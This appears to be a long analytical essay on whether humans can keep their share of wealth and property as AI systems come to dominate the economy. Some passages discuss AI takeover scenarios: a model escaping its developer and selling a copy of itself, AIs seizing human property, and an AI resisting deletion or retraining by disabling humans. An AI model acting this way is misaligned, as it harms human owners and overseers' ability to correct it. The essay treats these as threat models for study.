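An owner of wealth who wants something besides growth must eventually stop investing and use the wealth, whether the owner is a person who wants a comfortable life or an AI system that wants to fill the world with paperclips. In a 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked what would happen if some agents had "locust-like" values, meaning that they wanted only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible.

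His example is a race to settle other galaxies. A locust-like agent arrives in a galaxy and burns all of it to reach the next one perhaps 1 percent faster. A human who wanted people to live in that galaxy would not do this, and neither would an AI system whose goal was to make paperclips, because both would be destroying the resources they needed. The locusts might therefore claim the rest of the universe first. This would break Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption, since humans could copy the plan only by giving up what they wanted the resources for.

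Carlsmith distinguishes the locusts from the sides in an arms race, who waste money on weapons and would both gain from an agreement to buy fewer. Humans and paperclip makers could also gain from an agreement, because both lose if they burn galaxies in a race. The locusts do not regard the burning as a loss, so they have no reason to agree to stop. Other people could try to restrain them by force, but Carlsmith worries that a power strong enough to do so everywhere could itself become oppressive.

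One commenter on the talk thought it about 80 percent likely that defenders would have the advantage in space. On that estimate, the expected loss from leaving the locusts unchecked would be about 20 percent of the future's value, since most of what others had already claimed would stay out of the locusts' reach. Carlsmith leaves open whether locusts are likely to exist.

Something similar can happen to ordinary companies. Blume and Easley report a study by Dutta and Radner of firms whose owners choose how much profit to keep in the business and how much to withdraw. Owners who want the most valuable stream of dividends cap the firm's reserves, so a long enough run of losses can exhaust them. Firms that serve their owners best are therefore less likely to survive than firms that keep more of their profits. Over a long enough period, an economy might fill up with such companies, even if nobody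 set out to build a company solely to grow.

By the earlier arithmetic, humans lose only a limited part of their share merely by having aims other than growth. An owner with modest fixed spending and a 30 percent return keeps 90 percent of her wealth relative to a holder who spends nothing, whatever that holder wants. Growth-seeking values become a lasting threat to the human share if they also bring a higher rate of return, as burning a galaxy does in Carlsmith's example. Another holder could match that return only by making the same sacrifice.

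### Hiring an equally good investor

People who expect the human share to last answer the argument from skill by saying that humans need not pick their own investments. Carlsmith separates labour from the values that direct it. When a parent hires a security guard to protect a child, the parent supplies the values and the guard supplies the labour. Similarly, an AI system could invest for a person and hand over the proceeds, so people could keep up even though human labour no longer could. Trammell likewise expects that once AI systems do the investing, everyone with the same budget for advice will get equally good advice.

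This answers much of Zvi's argument. If the best returns go to AI systems that someone has told to seek them, a human can give that instruction too. The human's returns then fall behind only if their AI system performs worse, costs more or keeps some of the gains.

Trammell allows that an established trading firm could at first get more out of an AI system than a newcomer with the same budget, because the firm has private knowledge that took years to collect. He expects this advantage to fade as the knowledge goes out of date. He also says that the rich could keep a lasting advantage if managing a large fortune takes less advice per dollar than managing a small one. Human wealth is scattered among billions of people, so AI systems that pooled their wealth might benefit most from this advantage of size. Funds that pool human savings would reduce the difference.

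The effect of fees depends on how the adviser charges. If humans pay a yearly fee of 1 percent of their wealth and AI owners have no matching cost, the fee opens a gap of one percentage point between their growth rates. At that gap, the human share of wealth falls from 99 percent to 50 percent in about 460 years. A fixed fee, like fixed spending, becomes trivial as wealth grows. Competition between advisers should push fees down towards the cost of the computing power they use, which AI owners would have to pay too.

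Loyalty is harder to secure. The reply assumes that people can build AI systems that pursue a human client's interests as effectively as other AI systems pursue their own, and can tell when a system fails to do so. Carlsmith calls the extra cost of pointing an AI system at the right goal an alignment tax, and an adviser that bore it would earn less for its client. The client must also be willing to follow good advice, including advice to reinvest nearly everything. Zvi doubts that people could keep making sound investment decisions when surrounded by far more capable minds.

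But humans as a whole can keep most of their share even if not every owner keeps up. Suppose AI systems start with 1 unit of wealth and humans with 99. The owners of 9 of the human units, perhaps a few foundations and patient families, match the growth rate of AI-held wealth. The wealth of the other human owners grows 2 percentage points a year more slowly. After 300 years, humans would still own about 90 percent of all wealth, but the share held by the slower group would have fallen from 90 percent to about 2 percent.

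## Whether human owners can buy into everything that grows

An owner can keep pace with the economy only if she can buy the things that are growing. If humans own everything at the start, AI systems must acquire some capital before their wealth can outgrow anyone else's. A commenter on Trammell's essay thought they would acquire it and that the human share would fall to roughly zero. The commenter cited *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, which the AI researcher Beren Millidge published in January 2025.

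Millidge compares humanity to the landed aristocracy at the start of the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats lost their dominance within 100 to 200 years, even though they had seemed well placed to own the new economy. They owned most of the capital, which industry needed in large amounts, and they ran the political system. Four of his five explanations for their decline concern access to new wealth. The other is that managers control a company in practice because they know it far better than its shareholders do.

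### How newcomers get a start

Before the Industrial Revolution, capital was mostly farmland, and its owners knew roughly what each field would yield. Factories, canals and railways were riskier but could earn far more and expand much faster, so industrialists who began with little overtook the landowners. Millidge expects AI to create new kinds of capital as well, perhaps including computing power and the AI systems themselves. Owners of today's capital may be slow to switch because they do not understand what is replacing it.

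Millidge doubts that an investor who cannot tell which new industry will succeed can own a little of everything instead. In an economic revolution, most growth comes from a few industries and from new firms, while a stock index mainly contains established firms. Nobody today can buy a small piece of every startup in Silicon Valley. A pension fund can invest in some of them through venture capital firms, but middlemen take a cut at each stage. Some of the fastest-growing firms also need little outside money. An early industrialist, for example, could buy one mill with a small loan and pay for the next from its profits.

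Even owners who supply the capital may miss much of the gain. Suppose a farmer can earn £100 a year from a field after covering his own living costs. The landlord knows this, and the farmer has nowhere else to go, so the landlord can charge almost £100 in rent. Now suppose a manufacturer could earn £500 a year from a factory on the same field. If landlords compete for his business, he pays little more than £100 and keeps nearly £400. Even a cartel of landlords would struggle to charge him £500, because only he knows what the factory will earn.

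Millidge calls this value leakage. Humans who lend or rent out capital to AI entrepreneurs would receive the market price for it, and the entrepreneurs would keep whatever they earned beyond that. To prevent all leakage, human owners would have to charge every borrower exactly what the capital was worth to that borrower, which is hardest when the technology is new. Millidge's argument applies only if AI systems trade for their own profit. If the landlord had owned the manufacturer, the landlord would have received the £400 too.

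### How fast a leak adds up

Millidge says that even a 1 percent leak would shrink the original owners' share geometrically. To see how quickly, let s be the human share of wealth and f the fraction of the gains on human-owned capital that AI systems keep. When the economy doubles, human capital produces a gain of s and humans keep s × (1 − f) of it. Their new share is:

(s + s × (1 − f)) ÷ 2 = s × (1 − f/2)

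The table starts with humans owning everything and assumes that the leak stays constant.

| Leak (f) | Human share after a thousandfold growth | Doublings until humans own half | Time at one doubling per 15 years | Time at one doubling per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 138 | about 2,100 years | 11.5 years |
| 5% | 78% | 27 | about 410 years | 2.3 years |
| 20% | 35% | 7 | about 100 years | 6.6 months |
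| 50% | 6% | 2.4 | 36 years | 2.4 months |

Millidge is right that any constant leak takes the human share towards zero. But with a leak of 1 percent, the economy would have to grow by a factor of about 10^41 before the human share fell to half, and it would probably reach physical limits long before that. His case therefore depends on a much larger leak. He thinks existing owners probably receive less than half of the new value in today's economy, although he gives no data. The rest now goes to human founders, employees and customers, so it does not lower the human share. His estimate applies to AI only if AI systems replace these people and keep what they now receive.

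Value can also leak back to humans, who might sell land or services to AI systems at a profit, or tax them. If humans capture a fraction g of the gains on AI-held capital, the human share stops falling when it reaches g ÷ (f + g). With f at 20 percent and g at 5 percent, it settles at 20 percent. If f and g are equal, it settles at 50 percent, however small they are.

### What an index fund misses

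Under Sharpe's equality, from *The Arithmetic of Active Management* (1991), the woman with the index fund earns the market's return before costs, but her share of the economy can still fall. Suppose listed companies are worth 100 units and she owns 1 of them. Over some years they grow to 150 units, while founders build private firms worth another 50 units from almost nothing and then list them on the stock exchange. Her holding has grown by the same 50 percent, to 1.5 units, but the market is now worth 200, so she owns 0.75 percent of it. Her fund can buy the new firms, but only at a price that already includes their growth. Half of the economy's gain went to people outside the market, so her share fell by a quarter, as the formula predicts for a leak of 50 percent.

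Pedersen shows how much the market changes by considering an investor who bought every listed American share in 1926, then never traded again and did not reinvest her dividends. Within ten years her portfolio had fallen to about 60 percent of the market. That does not mean she lost 40 percent of her wealth, because a company that sells new shares at a fair price receives cash for them, so its old shareholders own a smaller part of a richer company. But she could have kept her fraction of the market only by putting in more money.

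An index fund has to make those purchases. Pedersen calculates that a fund holding all listed American shares from 1926 to 2015 would have had an average turnover of 7.6 percent a year, of which 5.3 percentage points came from new listings, further share sales, delistings and buybacks. Trading at these moments can be expensive. Newly listed shares have typically been sold at 10 to 20 percent below their price once trading begins. Informed investors ask for more of the underpriced shares, so passive investors have to buy some of their shares later at the higher price. New listings made up about 1.2 percent of the market each year, and Pedersen estimates the resulting disadvantage at 0.18 percentage points of return.

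Funds that track a narrower index also lose money when its membership changes, because other traders know what the funds must buy. Pedersen cites an estimate by Petajisto that this costs investors in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, at least 0.21 to 0.28 percentage points a year. If human owners paid 0.25 points a year and AI owners did not, but their wealth otherwise grew at the same rate, the human share would take about 1,800 years to fall from 99 to 50 percent. The cost could be much higher if most of the market consisted of firms listed within the past year.

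Some of the shares that index funds buy come from employees' pay. Sammon and Shim (2024) find that when index funds are net buyers, companies are the main sellers and supply shares at a nearly one-for-one rate, with stock compensation as the likely main source. Workers thus acquire stakes through their labour instead of paying cash as savers do. Under full automation, existing owners would keep the shares once used to pay human workers if AI workers received nothing they could keep. If AI workers were paid in stock, some ownership would pass from humans to AIs.

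### Companies that the public cannot buy

Pedersen adds that nobody can be a passive investor in private companies, because an outsider cannot demand a share of every private deal on the same terms as everyone else. This matters more than it used to because, by Trammell's calculation, private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent now. His figures compare the value of closely held equity with the assets of nonfinancial corporations, so they include old family businesses as well as startups and do not measure how much AI wealth is private.

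Trammell's explanation is that more of a company's value now lies in ideas and technology, which outsiders find hard to assess. A company that explained them to the public might give away what made them valuable. Large private investors can examine the technology in confidence, so they will pay more for a stake than small investors would. Extreme inequality would further weaken the case for going public, since a company gains little from small savers if a few people hold nearly all the money. But Trammell thinks AI might also help small savers invest in such companies, by making the companies easier to value or small savings easier to pool.

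His essay gave the example of xAI, which the sultan of Oman could then invest in directly but an American with a workplace retirement account could not. That changed in 2026. SpaceX, which had taken over xAI, raised $75 billion when it went public in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026). Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, followed on 19 November with a larger offering. It set aside up to 20 percent of the shares for ordinary investors, according to Revell's *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (2026).

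Ordinary investors still got only a small part of the company. Anthropic sold about 980 million shares at $83 each, which valued all its outstanding shares at about $1.1 trillion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). So the offering covered about 7 percent of the outstanding shares, and the portion for ordinary investors was at most about 1.5 percent. Trading opened at $111.50, so anyone who had to wait until then paid 34 percent more than those who bought in the offering. SpaceX had opened 11 percent above its offer price.

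Index funds buy in later still. The Tech Portal notes that Anthropic could become eligible for the Nasdaq-100 index after 15 trading days, and Revell, in *Anthropic makes stock market debut* (2026), expected index funds and retirement plans to bring more Americans into the stock over time. But many of them already owned some of Anthropic indirectly through Amazon and Google, which each held a stake worth more than $100 billion at the offer price. Together the stakes came to at least an eighth of the company, even counting every share it might still have to issue. Trammell makes the same point about OpenAI, in which Microsoft holds equity.

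The two listings show that a leading AI company may sell shares to the public when it needs enormous sums for computing power, but that this can happen late. Private owners collected most of the growth that took Anthropic to $1.1 trillion, and the public can share only in later growth. This makes no difference to the human share, because those private owners are people or are owned by people. It would matter if AI systems held the early stakes, or if future companies could fund their own growth and never needed to sell shares.

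### What happened to the aristocrats

*Aristocratic Wealth and Inequality in a Changing Society* (Bengtsson et al., 2019) compares inventories of what Swedish nobles owned at death between 1750 and 1900. In 1750 the nobility made up less than half a percent of the population but held 29 percent of private wealth. By 1900 it held 5 percent. On these figures, everyone else's wealth grew only about 1.4 percentage points a year faster than the nobility's over those 150 years.

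Some of Millidge's readers objected that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Others replied that people notice the families that kept their fortunes and forget those ruined by revolution, conquest or land reform. The Swedish figures are consistent with both views. The average noble was about 60 times as rich as the average Swede in 1750 and still about 20 times as rich in 1900. Many nobles stayed rich even as the nobility's share of the country's wealth fell, partly because the nobility shrank relative to the population.

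In Britain, which industrialized first, the decline was slow to start. The historian W. D. Rubinstein found in *Men of Property* (1981) that landowners made up more than half of the country's richest people until about 1880, a century after the first large cotton mills. Many of the greatest new fortunes came from trade and finance, not manufacturing. This fits a small or late leak better than Millidge's picture of newcomers quickly taking most of the gains.

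Lack of access is also a doubtful explanation for the decline. British aristocrats could buy railway shares, and some invested in industry early. The Duke of Bridgewater paid for a canal in the 1760s to carry coal from his own mines to Manchester. Landowners who kept their wealth in farmland fell behind partly because of that choice, and partly because cheap imported grain reduced their rents after the 1870s. Their experience shows that people who start with most of the capital can fail to move it into what is growing, even when nobody stops them. It is weaker evidence that they were unable to move it.

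The industrialists also owned themselves. They could keep their profits, leave them to their children and buy out the people who had financed them. If an AI entrepreneur belongs to a human investor, its profits do too. For this reason, Trammell expects the turnover of fortunes between generations to disappear once entrepreneurs are capital that people own and pass down.

### Whether AI systems would invest for people or for themselves

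In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the researcher Tom Davidson responds to a paper arguing that humans could lose influence gradually, without a sudden AI takeover, as AI systems replace them in work, government and culture. Davidson accepts that people will stop earning wages, but he asks why AI systems would own capital at all. He argues that if AI systems earn no wages either, all income comes from capital and goes to the humans who own it.

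Even if AI systems did earn wages, he thinks competition might leave them with little to save. When people can quickly build more computers and run more copies of an AI worker, the copies compete for jobs until each earns only about what it costs to run. In the formula above, f would then be close to zero. Governments could also tax AI income at more than 50 percent and give the money to people. If AI systems would otherwise keep 20 percent of the gains on human capital, and a government took half of everything they earned, including the returns on their savings, the human share would settle at about 83 percent.

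Davidson also doubts that competition would force people to let AI systems own things. An investor who told her AI system to make her as much money as possible and never checked on it could move as fast as an AI system that worked for itself. Millidge partly agrees. He sees little direct commercial reason to build fully independent AI systems, and expects them to arise mainly through mistakes, hostile people or a slow drift towards more autonomy.

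In the discussion that followed, one of Davidson's critics cited Millidge on how hard it is to index a fast-changing economy. Davidson answered that people would not be limited to index funds, because their AI systems could look for opportunities and invest for them, as venture capitalists do for clients today. He thought this would fail only if the AI systems were fairly severely misaligned.

Another critic pointed out that most people in the United States and Canada then had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, even with an AI adviser. The barrier was mostly an unintended result of consumer protection laws and of rules that discouraged companies from going public, and had nothing to do with misaligned AI. A third participant replied that such rules restrict AI systems at least as much as people, and that a human would find it much easier than an AI would to qualify as an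 approved private investor.

The critic conceded that most AI systems would face the same barriers, but thought that a few would work inside the most successful companies and could copy themselves to exploit that position. The other participant did not see why those systems would gain faster than AI-assisted humans with the same access. He concluded that the rules favour the small group of people who are allowed to invest in the best companies, at the expense of both other humans and AI systems. SpaceX and Anthropic went public in 2026, so two of the critic's three examples no longer apply, but most people had already missed the companies' early growth.

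An AI system's starting capital might also be a stolen copy of itself. In *Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property*, which draws on interviews with the researcher Carl Shulman, Xu imagines a company that spends $1 trillion training a model that then escapes. The model has little money, but its copy of itself is most of what the company paid for, and a rival firm might buy it. Xu assumes that a monopoly on the model would be worth one to three times its training cost, that competition would halve the profits, and that the rival would win 10 to 50 percent of the market. He estimates that the copy would be worth $50 billion to $1.5 trillion to the rival, but his assumptions give an upper figure of $750 billion.

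The rival would risk dealing in stolen property, and Xu acknowledges that courts and distrustful customers could reduce the price. Without such a sale, the escaped model would start far behind. Xu compares it to a rogue employee with $100 million competing against a trillion-dollar hedge fund. Even if the employee's wealth doubled relative to the fund's every year, catching up would take 13 years.

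People might also give capital away. In the strongest case he could build against his own view, Davidson imagined a society in which people gradually accept that AI systems may spend some resources on their own preferences, and come to support AI rights partly because this justifies what they are already doing. Investors who object keep their share for a while, but become a shrinking minority. This requires only that owners stop insisting on the returns, not that AI systems outwit any investor. Davidson found the case more convincing than he had expected.

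### Legal ways for an AI system to hold assets

An AI system could hold assets through a company that nobody owns. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that American law already permits something close to this. A person sets up a limited liability company, writes an operating agreement that binds the company to follow an AI system's decisions, and then gives up her membership. The company is a legal person, so it can still own property, sign contracts and sue. Under many state laws, a company dissolves after 90 days without members, and Bayern's critics doubt that courts would let an agreement override such rules. Two companies might try to avoid dissolution by owning each other.

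Another possibility is a trust, in which a trustee, who must be a person or an organisation, holds legal title and has to follow the trust's terms. Some American states allow trusts that serve a purpose instead of a human beneficiary. A donor could try to set one up to pay for an AI system's computing power and reinvest the rest of its money as the system advised. The trustee could still refuse an unlawful instruction, and a court could replace a trustee who broke the terms.

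A legislature could also grant AI systems the right to own property directly, which some people favour because it might give AI systems a reason to respect the property of others. In the United States, however, Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024) have passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would go further and bar AI systems from owning property or serving as company directors or managers.

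A ban on AI personhood stops an AI system from owning capital in its own name, but it does not clearly stop a company, which is a legal person, from owning capital while an AI system makes all its decisions. The Ohio bill addresses this by restricting who may manage a company, but a human director could satisfy the rule on paper by approving whatever the AI system proposed, and the capital could then be AI-held in practice.

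## Whether AIs would have reason to respect human property

Each of these legal routes would let AI systems acquire capital without taking any from its current owners. But AI systems capable of running the economy might also be able to take human property by force or fraud. The premise that humans will keep title to their capital depends on AI systems not doing so.

Hanson, in *Prefer Law To Values* (2009), argues that sharing a mutually accepted law with robots matters more than what the robots want. He compares living among vastly more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. A retiree has few skills to sell, so she mostly wants neighbours who obey the law and respect her savings. He thinks humans could live comfortably on their "retirement income" if robots keep the peace with them using the same law they use among themselves. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he adds that modest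 savings today and secure property rights later could keep many of a person's descendants alive.

The comparison leaves out some of what protects a retiree. A British pensioner in Spain can go home, her government can complain on her behalf, and Spanish shops benefit from her spending. *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, an early response to Hanson, starts from the harsher premise that the powerful will take someone's property if it is worth more to them, after the cost of taking it, than anything the owner might produce with it. Under full automation, AI systems could produce whatever the owner could, so only the cost of taking her property would protect her.

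Hanson returned to the subject in *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about computer emulations of human brains, or ems, that run much faster than the originals. He called it "a reasonable hope" that humans would become the retirees of this world, since ems might be reluctant to rob people who shared their courts, banks and governments. The economist Bryan Caplan replied on Econlib that ems would live through millennia in one human year, so even if each generation had only a 0.5 percent chance of expropriating humanity, the chance in each human year would be about 40 percent.

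Caplan's figures imply about 100 generations a year. For humans to have a 90 percent chance of keeping their property for a century, the risk of losing it in each generation would have to be at most about 1 in 95,000. Hanson answered that he had offered hope but no guarantee, and that his book covers only the year or two that the em era lasts. Caplan's calculation assumes that the risk never falls. If a long record of respecting property makes each generation less likely to stop respecting it, humans who survive the early generations could be fairly safe.

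### Trade as a reason for peace

One reason to leave property owners alone is that they will have things to sell in the future. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, use this to argue that AI systems should have the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. They model humans and AIs as two players whose goals partly conflict. Each can either hold back or attack, which means trying to disempower the other permanently.

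| What the players do | Payoffs under present law | Payoffs with enforceable contracts and many trades |
|---|---|---|
| Both attack | 1,000 each | 1,000 each |
| Only one attacks | 5,000 for the attacker, 0 for the other | 5,000 for the attacker, 0 for the other |
| Neither attacks | 3,000 each | more than 5,000 each |

Under present law, humans and AIs face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does. If the AIs attack, humans get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If the AIs hold back, humans get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. The AIs face the same choice, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if both held back.

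Salib and Goldstein think present law could put AI systems in conflict with humans, because a company owns its AI system and may delete or retrain it at will. A company whose system shares 40 percent of its goals would want to replace it with one that shares 80 percent. A capable system would foresee this and resist. Since governments would probably help the company, the system would have a reason to disable humans in general.

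Threatening to punish the AI would add little, because it already expects deletion. A right not to be deleted would give the AI something to lose, but honouring it would leave humans worse off, so the AI might not trust them to do so. Whether the right helps also depends heavily on the payoffs. If a one-sided attack brings 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such right can make it worthwhile both for AIs to obey and for humans to honour the right.

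Trade can benefit both players. For example, an AI system might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time. In the model, both players gain 3 units from each trade, and they can keep trading as long as neither attacks. After 1,667 trades, each player has gained slightly more than the 5,000 units it would have gained from a successful one-sided attack.

In the model, peace is possible but not guaranteed. A player who expects to be attacked still does better by attacking and getting 1,000 than by trading and getting nothing. Peace also requires the players to be patient. Salib and Goldstein ignore discounting, the lower value people place on later gains, and say that including it would generally just mean more trades are needed. But if each trade is worth 0.1 percent less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000, which is less than a successful attack.

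Passive owners have a bigger problem, because they may have nothing to trade. Salib and Goldstein concede that if humans have nothing to offer, AIs would again do best by seizing human resources. Humans could sell those resources, but that would protect them only until the resources were sold, so lasting peace in this model depends on human labour.

One argument is that human labour could remain useful even if AIs became better at every task. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour might pay an accountant $300 to file her taxes even if she could do it herself in half an hour, because she could earn $500 in that time. Similarly, an AI system that was short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers so that it could use its chips for something more valuable. But an AI system that was short of energy might prefer to take the world's power supply, since humans need energy too.

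The benefits of trade would not protect someone who owns an index fund but does no work. An AI-run company that pays her a dividend gets nothing useful from her in return, so its managers could seize her shares without losing a trading partner.

### Why AIs might protect an owner who sells nothing

Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, tries to justify peace without relying on human labour. He works at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers. His argument has four steps:

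1. A complex economy needs secure property, because people and AIs work and invest less when others may take the results.
2. If a powerful group takes everything from another group, the remaining owners have reason to expect that they will be next.
3. AIs that own property and trade with one another would lose by making property insecure.
4. They would therefore leave human property alone, even if humans no longer did anything useful.

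Assadi calls the security of property a focal point, an arrangement people settle on because each expects the others to. For example, two people who have to meet in an unfamiliar city but cannot phone each other might both go to the main railway station. Similarly, owners respect one another's property because they expect others to respect theirs, and a large seizure would upset that expectation.

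Assadi's main example is Alaska, where property not owned by the federal government is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to remove Alaskans' rights, and they could easily win a war. Assadi accepts that other Americans care about Alaskans, but thinks they hold back mainly because a seizure would make everyone's property less secure. Each of the other 340 million or so Americans would also gain only about $3,000, and even a modest fall in investment could cost them more.

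In the February 2026 AXRP interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Assadi cites War Communism as evidence of how much damage expropriation can do. Under this policy, the Bolsheviks nationalised industry and requisitioned grain between 1918 and 1921. Assadi says that industrial output fell by 80 percent and the grain harvest by 40 percent. Russia was also fighting a civil war at the time, so these figures overstate the effect of expropriation alone.

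Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, was not convinced that AIs would see themselves in the humans' position, because they could take property only from those who did nothing useful. Assadi replied that AIs will become obsolete too. An AI that works and saves today may later have to live on its savings, when newer systems do its job better, so it would not want uselessness to be a reason for taking property. This answer assumes that AIs keep improving after they have replaced humans, and that older systems cannot be upgraded. If they can, Assadi wonders why humans could not be upgraded as well.

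Some AIs might expect to remain the strongest forever. Assadi thought seizing human property could hurt even these AIs, because weaker AIs might then demand higher wages or go on strike. Filan pointed out that the strongest AIs could take the weaker ones' computers and run copies of themselves on them. Assadi thought the weaker AIs might destroy the computers first, leaving nothing to steal.

Salib and Goldstein take the AIs' goals as given, whereas Assadi argues that property rights would give companies a reason to make those goals safer. If an AI could keep its wages, its developer would recover the cost of training only by building an AI that wanted to pay it back. Filan objected that a developer able to build such an AI could presumably make it do anything, so property rights would be unnecessary. Assadi expects the first AIs to be easy to align, but he thinks their successors' values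 may drift, and that people would then have to rely on property rights for safety.

The two arguments also depend on different assumptions about AIs. Salib and Goldstein's model can treat all AIs as one player, but that player must want to trade with humans. Assadi's argument works even if AIs want nothing from humans, but it requires many AIs that depend on one another and cannot fully trust one another.

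### Property rules that leave humans out

Assadi acknowledges that AIs would keep the present property system only if they would lose more than they gained by replacing it. He considers three alternatives: property for a single superintelligence, property only for those who can coordinate at a superhuman level, and property only for AIs.

A single superintelligence that could do everything for itself would have no trading partners to alarm by seizing property, so it could take everything. Such a system might emerge from a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their own software without additional computer chips. Whether one occurs depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Suppose that AI systems do all the research and r is 2. When cumulative research doubles, the systems become four times as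 efficient. The next doubling requires twice as much research, but they work four times as fast, so it takes half as long. If r is 0.5, they become only about 40 percent more efficient, so each doubling takes longer than the one before.

Assadi thinks there is about an even chance that the recent value of r is above 1. But AI researchers have also had more chips and data each year, whereas during a software intelligence explosion the supply of chips would be fixed and the AIs would have to produce their own data. He therefore puts the probability of an explosion at 5 to 10 percent.

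He published this estimate around the start of 2026, and it could already be out of date. He calls the available estimates of r "extremely noisy". The one he considers most reliable, which is also the lowest, comes from work on a single chess program, Stockfish. Better evidence on AI research itself could raise or lower his figure substantially.

The second alternative would protect only those who can coordinate at a superhuman level. AIs that trusted one another completely could agree to rob only humans. Assadi doubts they could reach that level of trust, because even rational parties may hide their abilities or be unable to commit to keeping a promise. AIs might show one another their code, but neural networks are hard to interpret. They might jointly build a "treaty bot", an AI system that enforces their agreements, but one party could secretly add a back door.

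On AXRP, Filan questioned whether AIs would need perfect trust to exclude humans. People trust one another imperfectly, and they still respect one another's property while taking what they want from animals. Assadi thinks people treat animals this way because animals cannot understand an offer. If ants could, people might pay them to clean the insides of pipes. Filan responded that animals seem to understand not wanting to be killed, and people kill them anyway. He also doubted that humans had already made every great advance in coordination. AIs might, for example, be able to simulate one another accurately before making a deal.

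Assadi's counterexample is a man who sells ice cream on the beach. He may not understand Amazon's software or corporate structure, but Amazon does not rob him. However, police and courts can punish Amazon, so the example shows only that a weak owner can live safely beside a much better organised one when somebody stronger protects both. Under the second alternative, the best organised AIs might be the strongest party.

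### Taking property from humans and nobody else

The third alternative, property only for AIs, does not require one dominant system or perfect coordination. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, object that people who expect to live off their capital treat property law as fixed. Property is a human convention, and AIs powerful enough to ignore it might do so.

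Assadi agrees that property is a convention. He notes that hunter-gatherers had little property and sometimes killed skilled hunters who refused to share. He claims that AIs would keep the convention because they would depend on it. Salib and Goldstein likewise think law could serve as a focal point even if nothing else forced the parties to follow it.

But people rely on focal points most when they cannot talk. AIs that could communicate might agree on a new rule in advance and specify whose property it protected. This is the basis of Zvi's objection that AIs might respect one another's property without respecting ours.

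Assadi replies that humans versus AIs is only one of many possible divisions, and that most natural divisions never lead to war. Groups that include both humans and AIs might compete with other mixed groups. He thinks denying AIs rights would make a war between AIs and humans more likely, because slave revolts have often ended in indiscriminate killing. In 1804, for instance, Haiti's ruler Jean-Jacques Dessalines ordered the killing of the French who remained there.

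The end of slavery also gives a reason to doubt Assadi's argument. The United States abolished slavery in 1865 and paid slaveholders almost nothing, but investors went on buying land and railway shares. Although emancipation ended a grave injustice and robbing humans would be one, a legal system can evidently abolish one kind of property while the rest stays secure. Assadi's own proposal depends on this, since companies would lose the right to own AIs and he does not expect other owners to panic.

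The disagreement depends on how AIs would interpret a seizure of human property. If they concluded that owners lose their property when they stop being useful, every AI that expected to become obsolete would have reason to object. If they concluded that only humans lose their property, even obsolete AIs would be safe. Older AIs might still doubt that the newest ones would stop at humans, especially if AIs differed greatly in ability. Assadi's argument works only if this doubt outweighs the value of everything humans own.

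### What conquerors took

Assadi looks for evidence in encounters between human societies with very different levels of technology, and finds that conquerors rarely took everything. Under the British Raj, some Indian royal houses kept their lands. Hyderabad's rulers lost theirs only in 1948, after India became independent. On AXRP, he adds that the Aztec royal family became Spanish nobility. The Mongols reportedly planned to kill the people of northern China and turn their farms into pasture, until the adviser Yelü Chucai persuaded them to tax the farmers instead.

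In each of these cases, the conquerors had a use for the people they spared. Local rulers helped the British and Spanish govern, and Chinese farmers paid taxes to the Mongols. Humans who did no useful work under full automation would not have this protection. The Indian princes lost much of their power, since the British controlled their foreign relations. They resembled shareholders who keep their dividends but have little say in what the company does.

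Indian Removal is a harder case for Assadi. By his account, President Thomas Jefferson wanted Native Americans to adopt modern farming. They would then need perhaps a tenth of their land, and the United States could acquire the rest through partly coerced sales. The Cherokees adopted modern farming and a government similar to the American one. Settlers invaded their land anyway, and President Andrew Jackson's administration forced them to move west.

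Assadi argues that removal was irrational because it taught other tribes not to trust American treaties and made later wars more costly. That may be true, but his theory predicts a different cost, that Americans would become less confident in their own property, and there is little sign that they did. The Supreme Court had ruled in 1823 that Native Americans could occupy their land but could not sell it to private buyers, so their claims already had a different legal status from a settler's deed. Georgia gave Cherokee land to white citizens in a lottery in 1832, and it became ordinary private property. This resembles the selective seizure that Zvi describes.

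Even Jefferson's policy would have taken most of the land. Assadi considers it economically rational, though not necessarily just, and says the Cherokees might have been better off under it. A similar policy towards humans could take nine-tenths of what they own and still make them richer, but it would leave them with a much smaller share of total wealth.

The colonisation of Tasmania is the clearest case Assadi knows of in which near-total expropriation may have benefited the people who did it. Rising seas had cut the Tasmanians off from Australia about 12,000 years before Europeans arrived around 1800, and the technological gap between the two groups was enormous. After years of violence, the colonists moved most of the survivors to a settlement on Flinders Island, where many died. Assadi stresses that the two groups had never shared a system of property and that the Tasmanians had no government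 the Europeans could negotiate with. But communication was possible, since the colonial government sent an envoy, George Augustus Robinson, who persuaded many Tasmanians to leave. The settlers wanted the land for grazing and did not need the Tasmanians' labour, because convicts could do the work.

These few cases suggest that being useful protected conquered people more reliably than sharing a legal system with their conquerors. The Cherokees had treaties, farms and a written constitution, but still lost their land. AIs might behave differently from settlers because they would develop inside an economy humans already owned, and they may not share the racism that Assadi blames for Jackson's policy.

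Filan also concluded from Indian Removal that property rights are hard to restore once somebody has broken them. He imagined that each AI had a 0.5 percent chance of expropriating some human property, and that the first to do so made it easier for others to follow. With 100 AIs acting independently, the probability that at least one would do so is about 39 percent. Assadi hopes that other AIs would stop the offender to protect the system of property rights, as the United States should have stopped the settlers who invaded Cherokee land.

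### Safer title and a smaller share

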